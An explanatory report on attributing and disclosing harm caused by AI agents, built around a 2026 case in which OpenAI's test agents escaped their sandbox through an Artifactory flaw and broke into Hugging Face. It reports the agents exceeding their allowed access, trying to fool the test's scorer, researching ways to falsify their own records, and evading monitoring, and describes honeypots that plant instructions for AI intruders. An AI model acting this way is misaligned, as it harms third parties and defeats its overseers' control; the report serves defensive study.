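# Attributing and disclosing harm caused by AI agents across organizations

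## AI agents, the organizations around them and what attribution asks

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human direction at each step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, buy supplies and test computer security. Much of this work happens on other people's systems, so an agent can harm an organization that has never heard of the organization running the agent. Attribution means establishing, with a stated level of confidence, which agent, model, account or organization produced the harmful action, and disclosure means telling those who need to know about it.

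Both jobs are older than AI agents. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues concede in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) that investigators face the same difficulty with human attackers. Agents also act at machine speed and in large numbers, and they add a class of incident in which nobody meant any harm.

### Agents, sandboxes and security tests

Inside an agent, the language model does the planning and ordinary software does the rest. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a loop: the model plans how to get further with its task, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome and starts again. The software around the model is the harness. It turns the model's output into an action, such as a web request or an email, carries the action out and passes the result back to the model as new input. (Some writers use the word scaffold for the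 parts that supply tools and memory.)

No sharp line separates an agent from a chatbot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, uses a practical cut-off. Among other criteria, a system had to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools and have write access to a computer. Write access matters most for attribution because it lets an agent do damage directly. A chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on its answer, and investigators can ask that person what happened.

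Developers, the organizations that train models, often test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the company's other systems and the public internet. Some of these tests are cybersecurity evaluations, which measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) runs such evaluations without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking, to measure the most a model can do. Containing the model then depends heavily on the sandbox. OpenAI loosened the isolation where tasks required it, letting some test workloads install software packages and giving others limited browsing. In July 2026, its models escaped their sandbox during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

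### The parties and what each can see

In an invented case, a furniture maker sets up a purchasing agent to find the cheapest hinges on the market. The furniture maker buys the agent's harness as a service from a software company, and the harness sends its model calls to a large AI company. The agent finds a supplier that the furniture maker has never dealt with and opens a trade account there with a free email address. The price of one hinge changes from hour to hour, so the agent starts checking it, at first every minute and by Sunday night several hundred times a second. On Monday morning the supplier's ordering system is down, its other customers can't buy anything, and nobody at the furniture maker has noticed.

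The furniture maker is the operator because it deployed the agent and set its task. The AI company that trained the model is the developer. The model host is the organization that runs the model and answers calls to it. The host is often the developer, but it can also be a cloud company or a specialist service that runs models others have released. The supplier is the affected party, and like most affected parties, it has no contract with the operator or the developer.

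Three more parties become involved once something has gone wrong. An infrastructure provider rents out the servers and network addresses that the agent uses. An authority, such as a police force or regulator, can take a report and, with the right legal basis, demand records. Chocron and colleagues use "authority" more broadly, for any accountable body with standing to ask a model host for help, including a platform's abuse team. Outside evaluators are independent organizations that test models or review incidents. For example, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved in July.

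These are roles, and one organization can fill several. A developer that tests its own model on its own servers is developer, host and operator. In commercial use, different organizations usually fill these roles. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and most of the companies selling them had not trained the model. When a business builds its agent on someone else's platform, neither the business nor the platform's provider fully controls or sees what the other contributed. In the hinge case, the software company knows the harness and the furniture maker knows the task, so an investigator may need information from both.

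Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observed in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the organization serving an agent can generally see all its outputs, while the provider of a website or tool sees only those that reach its own service. Organizations in every role can be compared in this way, by how much of the agent's output they can see.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
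| Developer (where it is not also the host) | How it trained and tested the model | Calls to copies that others host |
| Model host | Model calls, their times and the account behind them | What the agent's actions did in the world |
| Operator | The task, the harness settings and its own logs | The harm at the other end, until it looks or someone complains |
| Outside evaluator | The records that the developer or operator opens to it | Everything else |
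| Infrastructure provider | Who rented a server or address, and when | The agent's task and its model calls |
| Affected party | Actions on its own systems, source addresses, accounts there | The model, the session and the account with the model host |
| Authority | Reports it receives and records it can lawfully demand | Whatever nobody reported or kept |

The rows for the model host and the affected party show the central difficulty, which Chocron and colleagues call the observability gap. People who meet the agent can see what it does but not the model calls behind it, while the host can see the calls and the account but not the outside events that prompted the calls. In the hinge case, the supplier has millions of requests from a cloud company's addresses. The host has a log of a model deciding to check a price again, among logs from a vast number of concurrent sessions, and no shared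 reference number connects it to the supplier's requests.

The gap is different when an operator downloads a model and runs it on its own machines. There is no separate host to keep a log, so only the operator has the records of the model calls.

### The questions inside "who did it"

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin showed that "who did it?" can have several correct answers. In his example, someone attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer belonging to Karen, an 84-year-old in Arkansas, but George controls it from Greece. George belongs to a Russian crime group whose head recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service. The friend mentioned having problems with activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco. Lin's possible answers are the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately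 responsible. Which of these an investigator needs to identify depends on the decision at hand. Identifying the machine is enough to block the traffic, but not to prosecute someone.

An AI agent replaces the person at the keyboard with a model, an account with the model host, and a session (one continuous run of the agent, which the host records under that account). An investigator therefore has five questions to answer.

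1. Was it an AI agent? The supplier's logs hold millions of near-identical requests, and a badly written script could have sent them too. The earlier traffic is a better clue, since the same visitor opened an account and asked the sales desk about bulk discounts. It never declared itself to be an AI, which is common: Staufer and colleagues found no documented default practice of disclosure for 21 of their 30 agents.

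2. From which infrastructure did it act? The requests came from a cloud company's addresses. Lin warns that tracing an attack to an address is not the same as identifying the human behind it. Here the cloud company's customer is the software company, which runs agents for hundreds of clients from the same servers. Still, a complaint to the cloud company may be enough to stop the traffic.

3. On which model did it run? An ordinary web request doesn't carry this information, and the supplier needs at least a guess in order to know which hosts are worth asking. Thorough forensic work may not settle it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) drew on more than 17,000 recorded events and left the model unidentified.

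4. In which session, and under which account? The supplier depends on the model host for this. The account that matters is the one behind the model calls, which has nothing to do with the trade account that the agent opened at the supplier. One task can also start several agents and several sessions, so a host that has found one session may not have found them all.

5. For which organization? The account belongs to the software company, whose customer records lead to the furniture maker. In a nastier case the trail could end at a stolen account. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) requires independent proof of the link from action to agent and of the link from agent to the person or organization behind it. It adds that even a definite legal person at the end of the trail may be a front for someone else.

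Investigators can answer the five questions in any order. The furniture maker could work in the opposite direction from the supplier. Someone there might notice an unexpectedly large bill for model calls, check the transcript (the record of the session), and find the supplier's web address in it. Not everyone needs all five answers. The supplier only needs to identify the infrastructure to get its ordering system running again, but it needs the organization's name to claim compensation for a lost morning.

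### Detection, causation and responsibility

An organization can detect harm without being able to attribute it. The supplier's engineers may spot the overload within minutes and stop it without knowing whose agent caused it.

Causation is the question of why the harm happened. Even if the host has confirmed the session and the account, these would be the same whether the furniture maker told the agent to check prices constantly, the harness lacked a stopping rule, a web page contained text that redirected the agent, or the supplier set no limit on requests. In Lin's office example, network records correctly show that Susan's computer deleted a colleague's file, but someone may have tricked Susan or worked through her machine.

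Accidents used to fall largely outside the subject of attribution. Lin notes that attribution usually becomes a concern only after investigators conclude that somebody did the damage on purpose. This is a poor test for AI agents, because a supplier overloaded by an agent needs to find the operator whether it was careless or malicious. Finding a careless operator is also more useful, since it will probably switch the agent off as soon as it hears about the problem.

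Deciding who is legally responsible is a further judgement. *Acting with AI* (2026) separates auditing the evidence from allocating fault. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether the owner, the user who triggered the act or the deploying organization should be held responsible.

### Attribution as a matter of degree

Much of the thinking about how sure an attribution has to be comes from studies of espionage and sabotage between states. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) described attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty on several layers, and objected to the habit of treating it as a puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Investigators ask how the intrusion worked on the technical layer, what the attack's overall design was and what kind of attacker fits it on the operational layer, and who is responsible and why on the strategic layer.

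Uncertainty tends to grow as attribution moves from technical questions to questions of motive. Investigators can establish from log files how an intruder got in, but a motive is a hypothesis that needs other evidence. The Moonlight Maze intrusions came to light in 1998. US investigators could attribute them to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after adding intercepted signals, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings to the digital traces.

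Attribution is also political. Governments spend more on tracing attacks that did more damage, and they decide when an attribution is good enough to act on. Rid and Buchanan advise investigators to express the probability of their findings in words. In the hinge supplier's case, investigators might say that the activity certainly came from particular addresses, was very probably carried out by an agent, and possibly involved a particular model.

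Rid and Buchanan's view of attribution needs some adjustment for AI agents. The supplier can study its own logs for months without getting closer to identifying the account behind an agent, while a single match in the model host's records can identify it in an afternoon. Rid and Buchanan also held that only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. When an agent runs on a hosted model, however, a private company may hold the best evidence. Attribution then depends largely on whether that company will search its records, and at whose request.

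### Notifying, reporting and publishing

Rid and Buchanan count communication as part of attribution, partly because publicity brings in more evidence. After Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, became public, companies and research institutes analysed different parts of it. Publicity also warns the attacker. When the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese army hacking unit in 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for months.

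Disclosure includes notification, which means telling an affected party directly; reporting, which means telling an authority; and publishing, which means telling everyone. In July 2026, Hugging Face addressed all three on one web page, before it knew whose agent had attacked it. It published an account of the intrusion, promised to contact any affected parties directly, and said that it had reported the matter to law enforcement.

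Notifying an affected organization, disclosing an incident publicly and reporting it to a regulator do not substitute for one another. Suppose a furniture maker's purchasing agent slows down five suppliers' websites. If the furniture maker phones one supplier, that supplier learns the cause, but the other four learn nothing. If it instead publishes a vague post about a fault in its automated purchasing, the supplier may never connect the post with its own slow website. A report to a regulator may stay confidential.

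What each organization can do also depends on how far attribution has progressed. Until someone traces the agent, the supplier can publish and report what happened but has no operator to complain to. The furniture maker can't notify anyone, because it doesn't know it has caused harm. Provisions such as Article 73 of the EU's AI Act already require some reports to authorities. But according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), no standard yet exists for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents.

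## How the Hugging Face intrusion was traced to OpenAI

OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment on 8 July 2026 and entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and published its account on 16 July, but neither company knew whose agents they were until 20 July. OpenAI found the link while trying to warn Hugging Face about stolen credentials. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

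| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to a cybersecurity evaluation, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers a takeover of its internal package store and shuts the store down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
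| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents work inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure, with the model unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new internal alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and make the link |
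| 21 July | OpenAI publishes |

### The route between the two companies

The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Their sandbox had no direct internet connection, but it could reach Artifactory, JFrog software that OpenAI uses internally to store software packages. Agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to get out of the sandbox.

From there they took over a small application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put online to run submitted code, and used it as their base for attacking Hugging Face. They also kept files and stolen credentials in someone's account at a storage company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Anyone at Hugging Face tracing the traffic back would therefore have reached Modal's customer first, with OpenAI at least one step further back.

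### Rebuilding the attack from the victim's side

Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to its summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

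While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the application at Modal. It reconstructed the intrusion by matching the agents' commands in those logs with logs from its own platform, including those of the machines that process datasets.

The outside logs mattered a great deal because Hugging Face's own logs could not have recorded much of the agents' early activity. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reproduces daily totals that place nearly 5,000 of the actions on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems.

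Most of the 17,600 actions failed, and the successful path was hard to find among them. The agents had also split up and encrypted many of their payloads. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that reconstruction by hand was impractical. The company used language models to rebuild the timeline, decode most of the payloads and list the exposed credentials. In its first disclosure, it estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days.

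Hugging Face first tried to do the forensic analysis with leading commercial models, which it accessed through their hosts. The analysis required sending the models large volumes of real attack commands, and the hosts' safety filters blocked the requests. Such filters have little basis for distinguishing an incident responder from an attacker, since both may submit exactly the same code. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Running it on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

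Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. It added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. The company did not say how much time it lost to the refusals, so it is hard to judge how much they slowed the investigation. It also did not name the hosts. If OpenAI was one of them, pieces of the attack log reached OpenAI's servers before anyone there suspected a connection.

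By 16 July Hugging Face was confident that an AI agent had carried out the intrusion, and thought its harness looked built for security research. It could suggest only that the model was either a hosted one that someone had jailbroken or an open-weight one without safeguards, and both suggestions were wrong. OpenAI was running its own models with safeguards deliberately reduced, and an unreleased research prototype did most of the damage. The mistake was reasonable, but an investigator relying on it would have asked model hosts about rogue customers instead of asking developers whether they had lost control of a test.

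Hugging Face's evidence was even weaker on motive. The company inferred that the agents had come to steal the answers to their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, drew on the agents' recorded reasoning and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. It would have been hard to distinguish the two motives using only Hugging Face's logs, since both involve breaking in and copying files about the test.

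The basic chronology isn't fully settled. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first recovered command with full administrator rights on the outside application to 04:01 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first confirmed access of that kind to 11:34. The times may differ because OpenAI counted only confirmed access and its investigators lacked the earlier record.

### From a customer's question to a match

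On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. The victim and the operator were therefore in contact three days before either knew the other's role. OpenAI does not mention searching its own agents' records at this point. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

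Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity around Artifactory. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and started shutting down the evaluation that afternoon. Nothing yet linked the activity to Hugging Face. By then, the agents had turned to attacking OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI says these attacks played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

The investigation led to the Organization 1 account where the agents had been storing material. OpenAI preserved the files, and on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials in them. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. It also said its investigators had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory.

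That same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack to an "AI agent framework". OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

### How much each match proves

The two matching credentials showed that both companies were dealing with the same stolen material. But someone other than the agents could have used it, because stolen credentials can be passed on and the agents had left theirs where the public could reach them. The match would be even weaker evidence if the two came from a set of 14 user credentials that an agent had found in a public dataset on 10 July, since anyone could have found those. OpenAI doesn't specify which two matched. It concluded only that the companies might be investigating the same incident.

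The shared storage account is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it belonged to an unconnected user and the agents had found its password in a public archive of leaked text. If an attacker had opened the account for its own use, outsiders shouldn't have had the password, and finding the account in two places would tie both to the same attacker. Here, two separate intruders could have used the account in the same week, though that would be quite a coincidence given that the credentials matched as well.

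Only the hostname pointed to a particular organization. But a hostname in an attacker's logs may belong to a target rather than the attacker, and the agents had attacked Artifactory. An attacker could also insert another company's hostname to mislead investigators.

The three matches make it very likely that one campaign involved both companies, but they do not show that it began at OpenAI. An outside attacker could have produced the same matches by breaking into OpenAI and then Hugging Face and storing what they stole from both in one account. OpenAI could rule this out because its responders had already traced the activity around Artifactory to its own evaluation and it held the agents' transcripts. Hugging Face could not have ruled it out through its own forensic work alone.

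Attributing the intrusion to the wrong company could have been harmful. Schneier on Security predicted an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

If Hugging Face's evidence included OpenAI's hostname, it is odd that the intrusion wasn't traced to OpenAI sooner. OpenAI's report doesn't explain this, and Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July doesn't mention a hostname. Hugging Face may not have found it by then, since it was still working through thousands of actions, many of them encrypted. The name may not have been recognisable as OpenAI's. Or Hugging Face may have recognised it and assumed OpenAI was another victim. It would be useful to know which, because faster decoding would help in the first case and calling OpenAI would help in the third.

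Other evidence pointing to OpenAI was publicly available. The agents had used a link-shortening service to create almost a million web links, each holding a fragment of code and the address of the next link. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation published on 25 September, reassembled more than 80,000 payloads from these chains. One of the first chains the investigators decoded referred to OpenAI's internal Artifactory. Hugging Face told them that it already had the payloads but hadn't known about this list of links, which had stayed online for more than two months.

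Even so, an outsider might not have solved the case easily in July. The investigators had a head start because three of them had just learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their start-up's product in June, and everyone knew by then that the Hugging Face attack had come through OpenAI's Artifactory.

### The earlier warnings inside OpenAI

The message board began in May, when agents got stuck on tasks because a file was missing. One left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had the file. Others found the note and added their own. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and also found that agents were reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.

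Agents also acted on Hugging Face's site that day, nearly seven weeks before the main intrusion. They found six exposed user credentials, used them to create a repository, and set up a small relay program there. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack. Its report doesn't mention OpenAI notifying Hugging Face or the people whose credentials the agents used at the time. It also doesn't make clear when OpenAI learned of the activity.

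On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders linked the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' heavy use brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorized user and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog. It restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

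OpenAI gives two reasons why these signals had so little effect. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July, or did not see why it mattered. This kind of behaviour also did not fit clearly into either of the company's categories, safety incident and security incident. The first reason is incomplete, because responders had identified the board on 27 June, eight days before the discovery of 5 July, but the information did not get from them to the leadership. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no reasoning from its employees, which would have helped explain this failure.

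JFrog received a notice because software companies have an established practice for reporting flaws. No comparable practice existed for telling Hugging Face that agents had been using its customers' credentials. Most of the damage OpenAI's staff knew about before 8 July was to OpenAI's own systems, so apart from the activity of 26 May, there was little to notify anyone about. The stronger criticism of OpenAI is that it restarted the evaluations so soon.

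### What the third parties add

Modal's customer and the account holder at Organization 1 were also victims. The agents gained full control of the customer's container (the isolated space where its application ran), but Modal confirmed that its platform was not compromised. At Organization 1, OpenAI found no sign of harm beyond the misuse of one user's account.

An investigator in a hurry could easily have blamed the third-party infrastructure provider or the researchers who maintain ExploitGym, though neither had done anything wrong. Hugging Face had to be careful about whose application the agents had used. In the early wording that skybrian-links preserves, the application ran "on a third-party provider's infrastructure". The version quoted by Schneier on Security specifies that a user of the provider was hosting it, and makes clear that the ExploitGym researchers had no part in running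 OpenAI's evaluation.

Both bystanders also held essential evidence. Hugging Face's reconstruction depended on logs from the container at Modal, and OpenAI found the matching credentials in the account at Organization 1. If someone had wiped the container and the account to stop the attack, the agents would have lost their base, but the investigators would also have lost their best leads.

### Naming "the" agent

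Hugging Face referred to "the agent" in the singular, but METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in total, running on several models, and meant to keep each one isolated from the rest.

The research prototype carried out most of the intrusion, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public, did the rest. One of the Sol agents reused another agent's break-in method. A second took a stolen credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. A correct account of that access would include both the agent that used the credential and the one that stole it, which worked in different sessions and possibly on different models.

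On 19 July, after the first agents had finished, agents running on yet another internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access to it.

Knowing which model was involved doesn't show what any one agent did, either. About 500 of the agents on the board did not take part in the attack. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the LessWrong posting of METR's report, pointed to one that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. They also pointed to an agent labelled 38148C, which had found the Hugging Face credentials and uploaded the malicious dataset but later vetoed a plan to deceive people. Investigators can make such fine distinctions from the transcripts but not from the victim's logs.

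None of this made it harder to identify the organization, because OpenAI was the developer, model host and operator for all of these agents. The intrusion would have been much harder to trace if agents from several companies had shared the board. Each host would have had records of only part of the activity, and the host of the agent that stole a credential might have had no record of the credential being used.

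The transcripts need some scrutiny. METR found that agents, mistakenly believing that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, had researched ways to falsify their own records and built working prototypes. OpenAI replies that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Hugging Face's logs provide a partial check on this because they contain a copy of the agents' commands that OpenAI did not control.

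METR's review is the main outside check on OpenAI's account, but it has clear limits. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. They couldn't query the research prototype, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. In one case the commenters quote, the analysing model's output did not state explicitly that an agent's code submission to Hugging Face was plainly deceptive.

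Some of the commenters also objected to OpenAI's power to redact the report, and one refused to call it independent. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. That seems good enough for the central finding, which fits Hugging Face's separate evidence. The report's limited scope is a greater weakness for a study of attribution. METR did not examine the May incidents or OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of how the companies traced the intrusion to OpenAI between 16 and 20 July rests on what they have published.

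### What depended on chance

The alert of 19 July was lucky, because it came from an attack on OpenAI's own network that had nothing to do with Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would have had no alert to investigate on 19 July, and nothing in its report suggests that it would otherwise have searched its records. It was also lucky that the agents left Hugging Face's credentials in the storage account.

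The next steps depended more on good practice. OpenAI kept the files it found and contacted the owner of the credentials before it suspected that the two incidents were connected. Hugging Face had recorded which credentials it had replaced, so it could answer immediately. An ordinary warning to an affected company completed the attribution. Hugging Face's publication on 16 July probably mattered less than it appears to, because OpenAI would have had reason to contact the company about the credentials anyway.

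Hugging Face and OpenAI missed their easiest chance to identify the source sooner when they spoke on 17 July. Hugging Face had described a swarm of agents working from short-lived sandboxes, apparently with a security-research harness. OpenAI had been running large numbers of agents on a hacking test, and its responders had caught some of them misusing its network three weeks earlier. If OpenAI had asked whether the attacker might be its own, or if Hugging Face had shared its indicators of compromise (technical traces that victims can compare), the companies could have used the hostname to confirm the source that day, provided Hugging Face had found it by then.

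Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it had extracted such indicators, but it listed none. Even its later interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, removes or disguises hostnames. Hugging Face had good reason not to publish them, because a published hostname can expose an innocent company to suspicion or attack. Sharing them privately with other companies would have avoided most of that risk.

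A match on 17 July would have saved three days and might have prevented the attack on OpenAI's own network two days later. It would have come too late for Hugging Face, because the intrusion had ended on 13 July. Only action inside OpenAI could have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI now has language models checking its agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, and estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI made it afterwards, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the staff on call had let the run continue.

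## Recognising an AI agent and its model from the traces it leaves

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face was right that an AI agent had broken into its systems but wrong about the kind of model behind it. Recognising an agent is easier than naming its model. Agents behave differently from both people and fixed scripts, but agents running on different models use the same standard tools and often send much the same commands.

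### Signs that an intruder is an agent

Investigators working for the attacked organization usually have the intruder's commands, their timestamps and the source addresses. Five kinds of trace suggest an AI agent, but each could have another cause.

| Trace | Why it suggests an agent | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The intruder meets an unexpected error and sends a specific fix within seconds | A script with prepared fallbacks, or a skilled person pasting in ready-made commands |
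| Volume | Thousands of varied actions continue for days | Scanning software, or a team working in shifts |
| Many short-lived attempts | Agents run in parallel and lose track of what has already worked | Scripts that retry automatically |
| Text typical of language models | Comments explain the purpose of code meant to run once | A person who asked a chatbot for the code and ran it by hand |
| Harness files | The machine holds an agent's prompts, settings or session logs | Somebody else's legitimate agent on the same machine, or planted files |

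Speed is evidence of an AI agent only when judged against the work done. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an extortion attack on a company's database that the security firm Sysdig captured. The intruder created an administrator account, failed to log in with it, and 31 seconds later sent 15 lines of new code that fixed the fault. A script could have retried in milliseconds, but only with a fix that someone had written in advance, and a person would probably have needed more than half a minute to work one out.

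The same attack shows the limits of text as evidence. The intruder's code was full of comments explaining each step, including which databases were most worth destroying. Clark argues, reasonably, that people don't annotate throwaway code like this. The comments show that a model wrote the code, but a person might still have decided when to run it. The origin of the Bitcoin address in the ransom note is even less clear. The address is a standard example in developer documentation, so a model may have reproduced it from training data. It is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, so the operator may have supplied it. Clark couldn't tell which without seeing the agent's instructions. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* notes that nobody outside Sysdig has confirmed the case, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks.

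An earlier Sysdig case, from 10 May 2026, makes a good test of how much these signs can prove, because the investigators had only the commands that reached the attacked systems. The intruder broke into a server for running data-analysis code and went on to copy an internal database. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, gives four reasons for thinking that an agent was choosing the commands as it went:

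- It copied database tables that it seemed to have guessed at.
- It left a planning remark in Chinese ("see what else we can do") among its commands.
- It formatted output for a program to read.
- It took passwords and names from the output of one step and used them in the next.

Two of these signs are weaker than Clark suggests. The intruder had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds before copying the one whose name it supposedly guessed, so it may have read the name there. Clark also argues that no person could have left the remark while working from six addresses at a sub-second pace. But the commands printed in the report are 8 to 22 seconds apart, and the intruder was using a service that would have spread a person's traffic over many addresses too. The other two signs are stronger in combination. The intruder was reading each result and acting on it within seconds,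 and it asked for those results in a form that suits software. An agent is still the best explanation, though I wouldn't call it "clear-cut", as Clark does.

Some signs of an AI agent come from its mistakes. Elastic, a security software company, lists several that Hugging Face's responders noticed in July. The intruder repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed expert moves with malformed commands, and searched for terms from the test it was taking. Elastic advises defenders to use such signs as context for other alerts and not to block traffic based on them alone. The search terms were the most useful for attribution because they hinted at the agent's purpose.

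Knowing that a visitor is an agent doesn't establish that it is an attacker. According to HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, fast navigation and automated form filling were once signs of an attack but are now normal for shopping agents. Current figures also miss many agents. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* reports that they count only AI clients that declare themselves or that defenders can detect, and that attackers run their own models, which neither declare themselves nor can be detected.

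### Honeypots for agents

A honeypot is a decoy system that a defender sets up for intruders to attack. No legitimate user has a reason to log in, so the defender only has to work out what kind of attacker each visitor is. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe one they built for the non-profit Palisade Research to distinguish AI agents from scripts and people.

The decoy looks like a vulnerable server that accepts remote logins. Its login message, some of its files and the output of common commands contain instructions addressed to a language model, such as a request to run a meaningless command first. An ordinary script can't interpret the request, but a person might follow it, so the decoy also measures response time. Palisade's own test agents, running on GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people need longer to read and type. Timing alone wouldn't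 distinguish agents from scripts, because most scripts also reply that quickly. If a visitor follows the first instruction, the decoy asks for the instructions the visitor was originally given.

Palisade ran the decoy on ten internet addresses for about three months and recorded 8,130,731 attempts, 8 of which looked like possible agents. One obeyed the hidden instruction, with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, but didn't reveal its own instructions. Another obeyed but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person.

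The project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows that the decoy had recorded 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents by December 2025. Only 3 of the 14 had also passed the timing test. The 14 are attempts, not separate attackers. Ten of them came from three addresses, and none of those ten passed the timing test.

These counts are too small to show a trend. They also don't show that attacking agents are rare, because the decoy covers only one kind of login on a handful of addresses, and an agent sent after a particular company would never visit it. The decoy also catches only agents that obey its hidden instructions. *Say Shibboleth*, a November 2026 paper on identifying the models and harnesses behind attacks, points out that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist such instructions. The paper also describes an attack agent that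 recognised open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed what to look for, compared with 19% without the list. Honeypots therefore tend to catch the less carefully built agents.

The timing test has also become less reliable. In Sysdig's July case, the logged steps around the failed login were 11 to 19 seconds apart, which Palisade's test would have attributed to a person. Hidden text can still help identify an agent. Clark reports that the agent in that case read text planted on the target and acted on it in a way that showed it had understood, and did so again in sessions weeks apart.

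Newer decoys are mostly designed to keep an agent busy. One, BlackSea, instead collects evidence by getting its own code to run on the machine the attacker is using. This could identify an attacker more firmly than any behavioural test, but the machine may belong to someone else.

### Cases with the attacker's own records

Investigators can use harness files to determine whether an agent was involved, and often which model it used. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a full record of every session on the machine where it runs. According to *Lab Notes* (2026), the record includes each command, its output and the time. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of prompt logs that attackers left on machines running Claude Code and similar tools.

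Investigators can normally see such files only if the attacker makes a mistake. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) says that proving AI use in an attack remains difficult, and calls one case unusual because the attacker left their development framework on a device that Sophos could access.

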